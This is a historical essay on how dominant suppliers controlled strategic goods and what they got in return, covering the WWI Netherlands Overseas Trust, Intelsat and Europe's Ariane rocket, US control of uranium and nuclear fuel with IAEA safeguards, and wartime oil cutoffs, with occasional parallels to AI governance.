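Dutch exports to Germany did not fall at first. The contracts left some goods unrestricted, such as tea and coffee, and the Trust's directors had asked for exemptions for luxury goods from the Dutch East Indies, which merchants then sold in Germany at great profit. Dutch farmers could also keep selling their own produce there. Members of the British Parliament were suspicious, and in July 1915 one asked whether goods consigned to the Trust had reached the enemy, as the UK Parliament's *Netherlands Overseas Trust* records.

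In 1916 Britain and its allies changed their method of control and limited neutral countries' imports to prewar levels. Dutch exports to Germany gradually stopped. A ration is easier to check than a promise about each cargo, because the controller only has to count what comes in. A country that imports no more than it used in peacetime can still re-export some of it, but only by using less itself. A later agreement between the Trust and the governments of Britain, France and Italy required nearly everything from overseas to come through the Trust, which supplied monthly figures for imports of rationed goods (US State Department, *Joint Agreement between the Governments of Great Britain, France, and Italy*).

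Dutch opinions of the Trust differed. The government depended on the imports but officially wanted nothing to do with the Trust, because it considered such a body fundamentally un-neutral. Contemporaries likened the Trust to a "state within the state" because it took over more and more of the government's work in trade and diplomacy. Its directors got on very well with the British in 1915 and 1916, and had business reasons to. Van Aalst, its chairman, for example, was also president of a company that shipped coffee and tobacco from the Indies. One hostile view is that exemptions of this kind blinded the directors to their country's interests. But the country stayed out of the war and its people continued to receive overseas food, which suggests that the bargain served more than a few merchants.

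Kruizinga suggests several reasons why Germany tolerated the arrangement for longer than one might expect. German diplomats sent home few reports about the Trust, exports to Germany held up at first, and in May 1915 the Trust set up a subcommittee for German contraband, which kept up the appearance of serving both sides. The leaks may therefore have helped the settlement survive. If the Trust had cut off all German supplies when it signed its first contract in January 1915, Germany would have had much less reason to respect Dutch neutrality.

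The bargain began to fail in 1917, when German submarines made the compulsory stop in a British port nearly impossible and relations between the Trust and the Allies worsened. The United States then added its own demands. Terms from 1918 in the US State Department's records include refusing import licences to anyone on an American blacklist and reporting every application to a joint committee. The Trust closed after the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, when it was no longer needed.

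### Intelsat gave its members votes and a share of the revenue

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites, which relay telephone calls and television between distant ground stations. In 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to set up a global system with other countries. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European nations agreed to own the system jointly through an organisation called Intelsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

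The Europeans had little bargaining power. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that their technology was not good enough. Comsat ordered Intelsat's first satellite before anyone signed the agreement. Members had to accept Comsat as manager and the principle of a single global system, which ruled out regional competitors.

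In return, members could invest in the system and receive a share of its revenue. They had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and could own the ground stations on their territory. Their companies could also bid for contracts, but American firms were well ahead, so this right was worth less than it seemed. Around 1971 the United States supplied 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital and received 92 per cent of its spending.

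Members also had votes, weighted by how much they expected to use the system. Planners estimated this from international telephone traffic and also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico were included. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 per cent, but other accounts put it at 61, which fits the rules better. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent of the votes between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion. A 61 per cent share would have fallen to 50.6, just above the 50.5 per cent minimum that Forethought says the United States was guaranteed, whereas 60.1 would have fallen to 49.9.

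The United States could therefore block any decision, but it couldn't take the most important ones alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the extra requirement for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, fell to 8.5 per cent. The Europeans could then no longer block a proposal that the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan all supported. Most votes were unanimous in practice, though members who know they will lose may see little point in forcing a vote.

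These were interim terms. The United States had secured a quick agreement in its favour by promising to renegotiate, and the talks began in 1969. The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973 and capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system. Comsat lost its veto, and by 1979 it had handed management to Intelsat. Members could now set up regional systems if these were technically compatible with Intelsat and did it no significant economic harm. Intelsat would give an opinion on each proposal but could not punish a member that ignored its opinion.

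The United States made its concessions mainly because it wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and influence in newly independent countries. The concessions look like the model of restraint described earlier, in which a controller gains by limiting itself, but fear of rivals was not the main motive. The United States had committed itself to an international project under little pressure and before it consulted other countries. Grosselin likewise concludes that American governments put cooperation, especially with developing nations, ahead of short-term profit.

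### The rocket as a means of enforcement

Outside the Soviet Union, only the United States had rockets powerful enough to put communications satellites in orbit, and Intelsat's members had no vote over their use. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (Bundy, 1965), which the president's national security adviser sent to departments in September, set out the policy President Johnson had approved on helping other countries develop communications satellites. The United States would give no help that significantly encouraged separate systems. It would consider requests for satellite or rocket technology only if the foreign government promised in writing to use it in line with Intelsat's rules.

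The United States was strict with equipment that countries could use to leave Intelsat but generous with ground stations, because each new station brought Intelsat another customer and did nothing to help its owner put a satellite in orbit. In March 1966 President Johnson told agencies, through the White House's *NSAM 342* (1966), to encourage less-developed nations to build ground stations.

Johnson's officials came to think the 1965 policy too harsh. Some at NASA warned that the Europeans might build a competing system if they felt like puppets in Intelsat. Others had a military reason for helping European civilian rockets. France was building solid-fuel nuclear missiles, and any money it spent on liquid-fuelled satellite rockets could not go to those missiles. In August 1966 the United States offered limited help to ELDO, a joint European organisation that was trying to develop a rocket.

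In July 1967, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967) softened the satellite policy. It began with a commitment to international cooperation and allowed agencies to judge each request separately. But the United States could still refuse critical technology if the recipient would use it in ways that conflicted with the single global system. The same limits applied to launching satellites, even experimental ones. Agencies did not have to accept the applicant's stated intentions. They enforced the policy through export licences, much as the United States would later do with computer chips.

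### Symphonie and the two-thirds vote

France and West Germany agreed on 6 June 1967 to build an experimental communications satellite called Symphonie, according to a European Space Agency (ESA) chronology. A French history of the project by AAAR (2014) says France wanted to share the cost and to limit West Germany's technological cooperation with Washington. Supporters hoped the satellite would strengthen Europe's position when the Intelsat talks began, and that asking the Americans to launch it would test their willingness to help a possible competitor.

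NASA replied in October 1968 that it would launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides could agree that the project was experimental. It asked the Europeans to follow Intelsat's rules if they later put the system to regular use. The project's directors took this to mean that the United States would not launch a commercial successor. They chose ELDO's rocket, Europa II, although it was likely to cost more and might not work.

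In 1969 the United States made a larger offer when NASA invited Europe to help develop its next generation of spacecraft, including the Space Shuttle. NASA's head, Thomas Paine, hoped that the Europeans would give up their own rocket and spend the money on joint projects. European negotiators answered that they couldn't afford both, so they would need American launches without political conditions. The Americans asked Europe to pay at least 10 per cent of the Shuttle's estimated $10 billion cost, about as much as Europe expected to spend on developing its own rocket.

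The United States tightened its launch terms during the negotiations. In October 1970 the State Department wrote that it would launch a European satellite unless Intelsat found against it, which the Europeans understood to require a two-thirds vote. In February 1971, after pressure from Comsat and American aerospace companies, the department wrote that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. If all 77 members voted, opponents would have needed 52 votes to stop a European satellite under the first rule, but only 26 under the second. NASA's acting head thought the change would end any chance of European participation unless the United States promised its support in the vote.

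By September 1971 the United States had stopped linking launches to the Shuttle, but it kept the two-thirds requirement and said it would treat Intelsat's vote as binding. Under the new agreements Intelsat could only give advice, but the United States could turn that advice into a prohibition for any country that needed an American rocket. The United States also objected to the area Europe wanted to serve, which included North Africa and part of the Middle East.

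In a set of decisions that began in December 1971, European governments agreed to prefer a European rocket as long as it cost no more than 125 per cent of a comparable foreign one. They accepted the extra cost as insurance against an American refusal to launch their satellites. If the United States did refuse a launch, the limit would no longer apply and they could pay the full cost of production and development.

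Europa II had failed in flight the month before, and Europe cancelled it in April 1973, leaving Symphonie without a rocket. The Soviet Union was willing to launch the satellite, but not before 1976. France and West Germany therefore returned to the United States and in June 1974 confirmed that the satellite was experimental and that they would follow Intelsat's decisions if they ever put it into regular service. An American Delta rocket launched it on 19 December 1974, according to ArianeGroup's *Symphonie 1*.

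### How far did the American conditions cause Ariane?

By then Europe had decided to replace the American rockets. On 31 July 1973, ministers from ten countries met in Brussels and approved the rocket that became Ariane. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* attributes the programme to the American refusal to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause". Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* quotes Hubert Curien, who led the French space agency and later ESA, as saying more mildly that Symphonie helped to bring about the decision.

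Others have made the claim more strongly. André Lebeau, another former president of the French agency, wrote in 1995 that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the Americans had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions. The Swiss space official Peter Creola said Nixon's 1972 statement on launches had a decisive effect. The American historian John Logsdon wrote more cautiously that American resistance had strengthened those in Europe, particularly in France, who already wanted an independent rocket.

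The timing supports Logsdon. European governments had been trying to build a rocket together since before Intelsat existed, and France and Belgium never stopped supporting the idea. NASA's reply on Symphonie came almost five years before the Brussels decision, and problems with money and management persisted in those years. Venditti (2019) reports that the historians John Krige and Arturo Russo traced the slow progress to weak common institutions, conflicting national interests and the lack of a shared industrial policy. More generous American terms would not have solved any of these problems.

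Some countries voted for Ariane in Brussels for reasons other than independence. West Germany wanted Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the American Shuttle, and Britain, which had always thought it cheaper to buy American launches, wanted a satellite for ships. France got Ariane in exchange for supporting both, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane* says the Belgian minister Charles Hanin worked to persuade the other nine, and they voted at dawn.

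But Lebeau's claim is about what would have happened without the conditions, and it deserves some weight. The strongest argument against a European rocket was that the Americans already sold a cheaper and better one. If they had sold it freely, the French would have had a much weaker reply. The conditions probably made a French ambition acceptable to reluctant partners, though Lebeau and Curien both had leading roles in the French programme and ArianeGroup builds the rocket, so none of them is neutral.

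The American conditions lost much of their force once Europe had its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew on 24 December 1979. Intelsat itself was one of Ariane's earliest customers and placed an order in 1977, as the man who proposed the launch company Arianespace recalls in Via Satellite (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Ambitious New Programs Planned* reported that Ariane took 40 per cent of the world's communications satellite launches in 1984. But independence has been expensive to keep. GRIP (2026) notes that Ariane still receives billions of euros in public money, although the American company SpaceX has transformed the market with cheaper launches. It adds that the countries paying for Ariane don't all value independence equally.

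Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, opened in 1971 and stayed small. Intelsat faced competition from national satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It became a private company in 2001.

### A trustee in wartime and a shared company in peacetime

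Monitoring was harder for Britain than for the United States, because coffee or copper could change hands several times after it landed in Rotterdam, and much of the trade to Germany was legal. Britain therefore needed a trustee inside the Netherlands, and it had to tolerate some leakage to keep one. The United States could see every satellite it launched and knew who owned it. But the same satellite could carry experimental signals one year and serve paying customers the next, so the United States asked for promises about later use.

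Britain and the United States also offered different things in return. The Dutch got their food through and won some profitable exemptions, but they had no vote on what counted as contraband. Intelsat's members had votes, revenue and technical knowledge, and most stayed even after they could have left. This doesn't show that shared ownership makes a settlement last longer. The Trust ended because the war did, and four years of war gave the Dutch little chance to find another way to import food past the British navy. Intelsat had decades to adapt, and its members were not choosing under threat of hunger or invasion.

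Shared ownership did not prevent replication either, and the Symphonie dispute helps to explain why. The United States gave other countries a say over the satellites but kept launch decisions to itself, and within a few months in 1970 and 1971 it reversed its rule for making them. A European government could win a larger share of the votes in Intelsat and still have no way to get its own satellite into orbit.

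## How long could the United States control nuclear fuel?

During the Second World War the United States tried to buy up the world's uranium, partly for its own bomb project and partly to keep it from everyone else. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 anyway. In 1953 the United States began offering nuclear fuel and reactors to countries that would promise not to make weapons with them and let inspectors check. By the end of the 1970s it was only one of several suppliers, but most countries still accept some version of that bargain.

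### Two places to control uranium

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and bomb makers want about 90. Raising the proportion, called *enrichment*, takes large plants that are difficult to build and run, so far fewer countries can enrich uranium than can mine it. The US Geological Survey (USGS) counts eight countries that each mine at least 2 per cent of the world's uranium. But three companies (Russia's Rosatom, France's Orano, and Urenco, which is British, German and Dutch) have most of the capacity to enrich fuel for other countries. USGS's *Uranium* also estimates that finding and developing a new deposit can take 15 to 30 years.

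To make 1 kg of uranium containing p per cent uranium-235, a plant that leaves t per cent in its waste needs this many kilograms of natural uranium:

(p − t) / (0.711 − t)

If t is 0.25, a kilogram of 4 per cent reactor fuel takes about 8 kg of natural uranium, and a kilogram of 90 per cent bomb material takes about 195 kg. But about two-thirds of the work of reaching 90 per cent is already done at 4 per cent, because the early stages have the most uranium-238 to remove. A country with an enrichment plant for reactor fuel therefore has most of what it needs to make bomb material.

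A country with uranium ore but no enrichment plant can still make a bomb from plutonium. Reactors that contain graphite or heavy water can run on natural uranium, and they turn some of it into plutonium. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so American control of enrichment could not have stopped it, though control of ore might have.

### The terms Britain accepted at Quebec

British scientists had worked out how a uranium bomb could be made before the American project was properly under way. But by 1943 Britain could not spare the labour and materials to build the plants, and the Americans had stopped sharing most of what they knew. They had also contracted for the output of Canada's uranium mine. Britain had such poor alternatives to working with the Americans that it made large concessions to resume the collaboration.

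Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. It left the president to decide later on what terms Britain would share in any postwar industrial or commercial benefits (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered fair. In return, neither country could use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent, and Britain got two of the six seats on a Combined Policy Committee that allocated scarce materials. The two countries would exchange research fully, but they would arrange case by case to share information about large plants, which Britain most lacked.

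A year later, at Hyde Park, Roosevelt promised Churchill that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. After Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated copy of this promise. According to a note in the US State Department's records, the secretary of war had to ask the British for a photocopy. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the exchange.

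### Buying the world's ore

In June 1944 the two governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, which scientists thought might also yield nuclear fuel. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, chaired the Trust. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes it as his effort to control the world uranium market.

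The richest known uranium ore came from the Belgian Congo. In September 1944, soon after the liberation of Brussels, the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, agreed to terms for supplying it to the United States and Britain in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (1944). Belgium would ensure delivery of ore containing about 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide, and give both countries first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium until ten years after the contract ended. Belgium could keep some ore for research and industry, but needed their agreement to use it for energy. The United States and Britain promised to help obtain the supplies needed to reopen the mine, and to let Belgium share "on equitable terms" in any commercial energy they produced from the ore.

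Although Belgium was the supplier, it accepted limits that a dominant supplier would normally impose on a customer. Secrecy weakened its position. According to a later Belgian complaint in the US State Department's records, the parties put off discussing an export surtax on uranium in 1944 because the tax would have revealed how important the ore was. The company that sold the ore bargained harder and insisted on protection against a fall in the value of money. Since American law forbade a contract tied to gold, the United States paid a 15 per cent premium on its share.

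The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* from December 1945 record these arrangements. Groves also reported that the Trust was seeking complete control of Portugal's deposits, and that mining of thorium-bearing sands had stopped in the Indian state of Travancore while Britain negotiated for them. He wanted to extract high-grade ore as fast as possible, and hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. The Committee reaffirmed a policy of exclusive control of all supplies, wherever they were, at least until a wider international arrangement was possible. Only weeks before, the American, British and Canadian leaders had called for an international commission on atomic energy, as Nonproarchive's *Agreed Declaration between the US, UK and Canada on Atomic Energy* (1945) describes.

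The Trust's ore soon caused friction between its members. In July 1945 the Committee assigned all of it to the United States until the war ended. The British recorded in the US State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* that this left them with no reserve. That autumn, according to US State Department minutes, the British ambassador told the Committee that Britain would build its own research establishment and reactor.

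Britain received half of the Congo's uranium ore from 1946, and the United States soon needed more than its own half. In January 1948 Britain let the United States have all of the Congo's output for two years and gave up its veto over use of the bomb. In exchange, Britain got some technical information and release from the commercial clause. The United States could dictate terms in 1943 but had to bargain by 1948, because its programme had come to depend on ore it shared with Britain. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

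### What 97 per cent meant

Groves (1945) reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* on 3 December that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 per cent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. This figure covers only output, though later writers often cite it as a share of the world's known uranium. Groves's figures for uranium in the ground were much less comforting. Britain and its empire controlled 60 per cent of the large lower-grade deposits that could soon be mined commercially, and Sweden controlled the other 40. The Trust's group had only 35 per cent of the still poorer deposits that might be mined after ten years or more if cost didn't matter, and the rest were in the Soviet Union and Argentina.

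Groves wrote that complete control was impossible, but he wrongly expected that the Soviet Union could not use its low-grade ore unless it completely disregarded the cost.

Groves was also telling Congress and the War Department how long a Soviet bomb would take. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* gives three of his estimates from the autumn of 1945. In September he said 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he said that a great power starting without any particular ideas would need 5 to 20 years, depending on its effort. In November he said 15 to 20 years, and probably 20, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who had less access to secret information, estimated about 5 years from 1946.

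The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Gordin warns against giving the physicists too much credit, because the obstacles Groves had in mind, including the shortage of uranium, were the ones that slowed the Soviet project most. But Groves underestimated how much Stalin could make an impoverished country sacrifice.

### Where the Soviet uranium came from

The Soviet Union was at first severely short of uranium. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) reports that in the spring of 1945 the secret police, who ran the mines, counted only 430 tons of available ore. *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (Ichikawa, 2021) puts the need for uranium metal in 1946 and 1947 at 200 tonnes, including 150 for the first two reactors. Central Asian ore contained about 0.07 per cent uranium, while the best Congolese ore was hundreds of times richer.

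The Soviet Union got some of its uranium from Austria and Germany, where search teams followed the army in 1945. Oleynikov (2000) writes in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* that about 40 atomic scientists went, at a time when the only Soviet atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. A team in Vienna recovered nearly 340 kg of uranium metal. In Germany, searchers found about 100 tonnes of crude uranium oxide, which German firms had made from Congolese ore obtained after the occupation of Belgium. The Soviet Union, the Trust's main target, therefore got uranium from the same colony that supplied the Trust. Yuli Khariton, one of the scientists who found the oxide, later recalled the project's scientific director saying that it had saved them about a year.

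The Soviet Union next turned to foreign mines. Of the 100.8 tonnes of uranium it obtained in 1946, 62 came from abroad, according to Ichikawa. It took over mines in eastern Germany and signed a secret agreement with Czechoslovakia, whose uranium mine at Jáchymov had been worked since the nineteenth century. At home it sent out 245 prospecting teams in 1946 and made prisoners dig. One mining and processing combine in Central Asia employed 9,897 people in April 1947, nearly a quarter of all workers at the agency in charge of the bomb.

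The supply of ore probably set the pace of the Soviet bomb project. Wellerstein (2012), in *Rare photos of the Soviet bomb project*, calls getting raw uranium the key factor in the Soviet timetable. If 100 tonnes of oxide saved the Soviet Union a year, the Trust's purchases may well have delayed it by a year or more, but nobody can separate that delay from the one caused by war damage. The purchases also gave every government a reason to look for uranium, which turned out to be fairly common. By the late 1950s uranium was so plentiful that the Trust's successor expected to stop buying from the Congo when its contract ran out in 1960, according to a report in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents.

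### Who would give up what first

In early 1946 a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, drew up a plan for international control for Dean Acheson's committee at the State Department. They believed inspectors couldn't police a world in which rival governments owned mines and enrichment plants, because the same materials could be used for power or bombs. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, so there would be "no lawful rivalry among nations" for them. The authority would also own the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Governments could run research reactors and other less dangerous facilities under licence.

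This would have made cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would not have all of them.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch made it tougher by proposing, on 14 June 1946, that violators always be punished and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto its own punishment. Acheson thought the veto restriction was useless, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. He also feared it would give the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse the plan.

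The harder dispute was over the order of the steps. Baruch's Authority would begin with a survey of the world's raw materials and take control stage by stage. The United States would not stop making bombs or get rid of those it had until the system of control was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order on 19 June. Governments would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls.

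Each side had good reason to fear making concessions first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveyors and given up its mines while the United States still had bombs. Even after handing those over, the Americans would have known how to make more. The Soviets also expected the United States and its friends to hold most of the votes in the Authority. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have lost its only bargaining chip before anyone could check what was happening in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union accepted periodic inspection of declared facilities in 1947, but it never accepted international ownership.

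Ten of the twelve members of the UN commission voted for the American plan on 30 December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. A fairer order of steps might not have saved it. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and it's hard to see what promise would have made him stop while only the United States knew how to build a bomb.

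### Fuel in return for a promise

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, and Britain was building a power station that would run on natural uranium. If the United States kept refusing to help other countries, someone else would sell them reactors, perhaps without conditions. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments give nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use.

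Congress allowed American nuclear exports through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which amended the law of 1946. The United States then signed agreements with dozens of countries, beginning with Turkey in 1955. A typical early agreement leased a country research reactor fuel made from uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, with a limit of 6 kg of uranium-235. The country promised not to use the fuel for weapons, returned it once it was spent, and let American officials inspect. Most governments could easily accept these terms because they had no means of building a bomb.

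The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. A draft of such an agency's functions, also in ICAAD's archive, includes arranging shipments, reviewing requests for material and perhaps later holding its own stocks. The IAEA never became much of a supplier, because the United States preferred to choose its customers and deal with them directly. The agency's main job became *safeguards*, the checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

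The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended the bargain to countries that bought nothing from the United States. Members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material and promise never to acquire such weapons. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their industries and spare their competitors, so the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants to inspection as well. About 190 states have joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

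### What the inspectors count

Safeguards work much like an audit. A country declares its nuclear material and reports every change, and inspectors compare the records with what they find. For each plant they calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should end the year with 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, then 3 kg are unaccounted for, and they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the difference. The IAEA's benchmark is the amount from which someone might make a first bomb, which it sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect the loss of that much fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and allows a year for low-enriched fuel because turning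 that into a bomb takes longer.

Power stations are fairly easy to inspect because their fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. Inspectors also put seals on the reactor and cameras over the pool of spent fuel. At an enrichment plant, they weigh the cylinders of uranium, measure the enrichment with radiation detectors, and wipe surfaces for particles that would reveal secret production of bomb material. Plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel are the hardest to inspect. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the possible error is 80 kg, or ten times the 8 kg benchmark, so inspectors have to rely heavily on cameras and on watching the process.

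An audit of declared material can't reveal an undeclared plant, and inspectors of data centres would face the same problem. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret weapons programme, partly in buildings near reactors they had regularly visited. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. Countries that sign it report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Access still depends on the country's government. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and the IAEA could no longer verify a stock of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

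Inspectors can't punish anyone either. The IAEA reports violations to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

### From one supplier to several

Through the 1960s the United States was practically the only country selling enriched fuel outside the Soviet bloc. It had three huge plants, built for the weapons programme, and could undercut a new competitor. Its low prices helped persuade European governments in the late 1950s not to build a joint plant, which fits the argument that a controller can use cheap exports to keep rivals small.

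That changed when customers began to doubt they would get the fuel. Orders for reactors rose quickly, but the US government wanted private companies to build the next enrichment plants, so it did not build one. In July 1974, with its capacity fully committed, it stopped signing new contracts. It also made some existing foreign contracts conditional. This came months after the Arab oil embargo, when many countries were turning to nuclear power because they no longer trusted foreign energy suppliers.

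Alternatives to American enrichment were already under way. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, which led to Urenco. It used centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that need far less electricity than the American method. France set up Eurodif in 1973 with Italy, Spain, Belgium and Sweden, and its plant opened in 1979. The Soviet Union, which by then had ore to spare, had also begun selling enrichment to Western Europe. When the United States closed its order book, customers turned to these existing rivals, and people could no longer argue that Europe could simply buy enrichment from the United States.

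Brazil was one of the countries whose contracts became conditional. In 1975 it agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and plutonium-extraction technology that the United States had refused to sell. The deal included safeguards, but Brazil later built centrifuges in a separate military programme that had none.

India's nuclear test on 18 May 1974 showed how weak a peaceful-use promise could be. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use the reactor and heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The United States could no longer tighten export rules by itself, because buyers would turn to other countries. In 1975 it therefore brought together the main suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, in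 London.

This became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 it published a list of items that members would export only under safeguards, and they agreed to be especially careful with enrichment and plutonium technology. From 1992 they also required most buyers to have safeguards on all their nuclear material, not just the imported items. The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus, but each member issues its own export licences and nobody can force a member to follow the rules. In 2008 the group exempted India from the 1992 requirement, mainly because the United States wanted it to. Countries that had given up weapons in return for trade could reasonably complain.

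When the United States acted alone, it achieved less. A 1978 law required its customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, even if their existing contracts did not. India refused, and the United States stopped supplying fuel for the Tarapur power station, which American companies had built. France took over the supply in the early 1980s. The plant stayed under safeguards, but India never accepted them on all its nuclear material.

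The United States later came to depend on foreign fuel itself. Its last old enrichment plant closed in 2013, and Russia came to supply roughly a quarter of the enriched uranium used by American power stations. Congress banned these imports in 2024 but allowed exceptions until 2028 because American utilities could not replace the fuel at once. Russia has also been gaining control of ore. Meduza's *Russia could control a third of world's uranium production by 2040* (2026) reports a British think tank's estimate that Russia mined only 5 per cent of the world's uranium at home in 2024 but controlled almost a quarter of mining capacity, including its foreign mines.

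### How much did control of supply prevent?

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. This lower number is weak evidence that the fuel bargain worked, because the bargain stopped none of those nine and most countries without the bomb never tried hard to build one.

Some evidence suggests the bargain made the spread of nuclear weapons more likely. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. This may be partly because countries already interested in weapons sought more help. But the help mattered in India's case, since the United States trained many of its nuclear scientists and Canada provided the reactor. Europe's escape from American control also helped weapons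 technology spread. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in 1975, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Nicholas Miller makes the best case that American pressure worked in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He argues that threats to cut off American trade and aid look ineffective because they work mainly by deterring countries from ever starting a weapons programme. He finds that since the 1970s, states that depended heavily on the United States have rarely started one, and that most of the states that did were less dependent. However, heavily dependent states often relied on American troops as well as American goods. In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a plutonium-extraction plant from France. It cancelled the purchase after the United States threatened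 to withhold finance for a reactor and warned that the alliance was at risk. With North Korea on its border, South Korea probably feared losing American protection much more than losing a reactor.

Alliances are not a full explanation either, since Britain and France were allies and built bombs. Sweden is a useful test because it had no American guarantee and had plenty of the uranium that had worried Groves. In the 1950s it planned heavy-water reactors that could have made plutonium from Swedish ore. It gave up its weapons plans in the 1960s after a long public argument, as many Swedes came to think a bomb immoral or militarily useless. Cheap American enriched fuel had also made the heavy-water reactors look like a poor investment, and Sweden's purchase agreements ruled out military use. The offer of fuel helped the opponents of a Swedish bomb, though it did not settle the argument.

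The supply bargain therefore seems to have worked best on governments that were undecided, or that had other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. It gave them something to lose and gave inspectors a right to enter. It did much less to sway governments that believed their survival depended on a bomb, because no amount of reactor fuel could compensate them for giving one up. Technology has also made control over supply easier to evade. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp showed that small teams in many countries had developed basic centrifuges with modest resources, often within a few years. A centrifuge plant is much easier to hide than the enormous plants behind the American monopoly.

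## What happened when oil and rare earths were cut off?

When India lost its American reactor fuel, France supplied it instead, so India never had to choose between conceding and going without. Others did face that choice when the United States froze Japan's assets in 1941, when Arab governments cut oil production in 1973, and when China restricted rare earth exports in 2025. Most had enough stocks to last the first weeks. After that, much depended on whether they could find another supplier in time and whether they could accept what was demanded of them.

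### Japan's oil in 1941

In the late 1930s Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States and another 10 per cent from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Its army had been fighting in China since 1937, so American companies were supplying oil for a war that their government opposed. President Roosevelt still hesitated to stop them. On 24 July 1941 he told visitors that if he had cut off the oil a year earlier, Japan would probably have gone to the East Indies to get it.

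Two days later, after Japan had moved to occupy southern Indochina, he froze its assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch authorities took similar steps. Under the American order, Japan could still apply to buy ordinary grades of oil up to its prewar quantities, but it needed separate permission to release the dollars to pay for them. A committee led by Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, never gave that permission, so oil shipments to Japan stopped.

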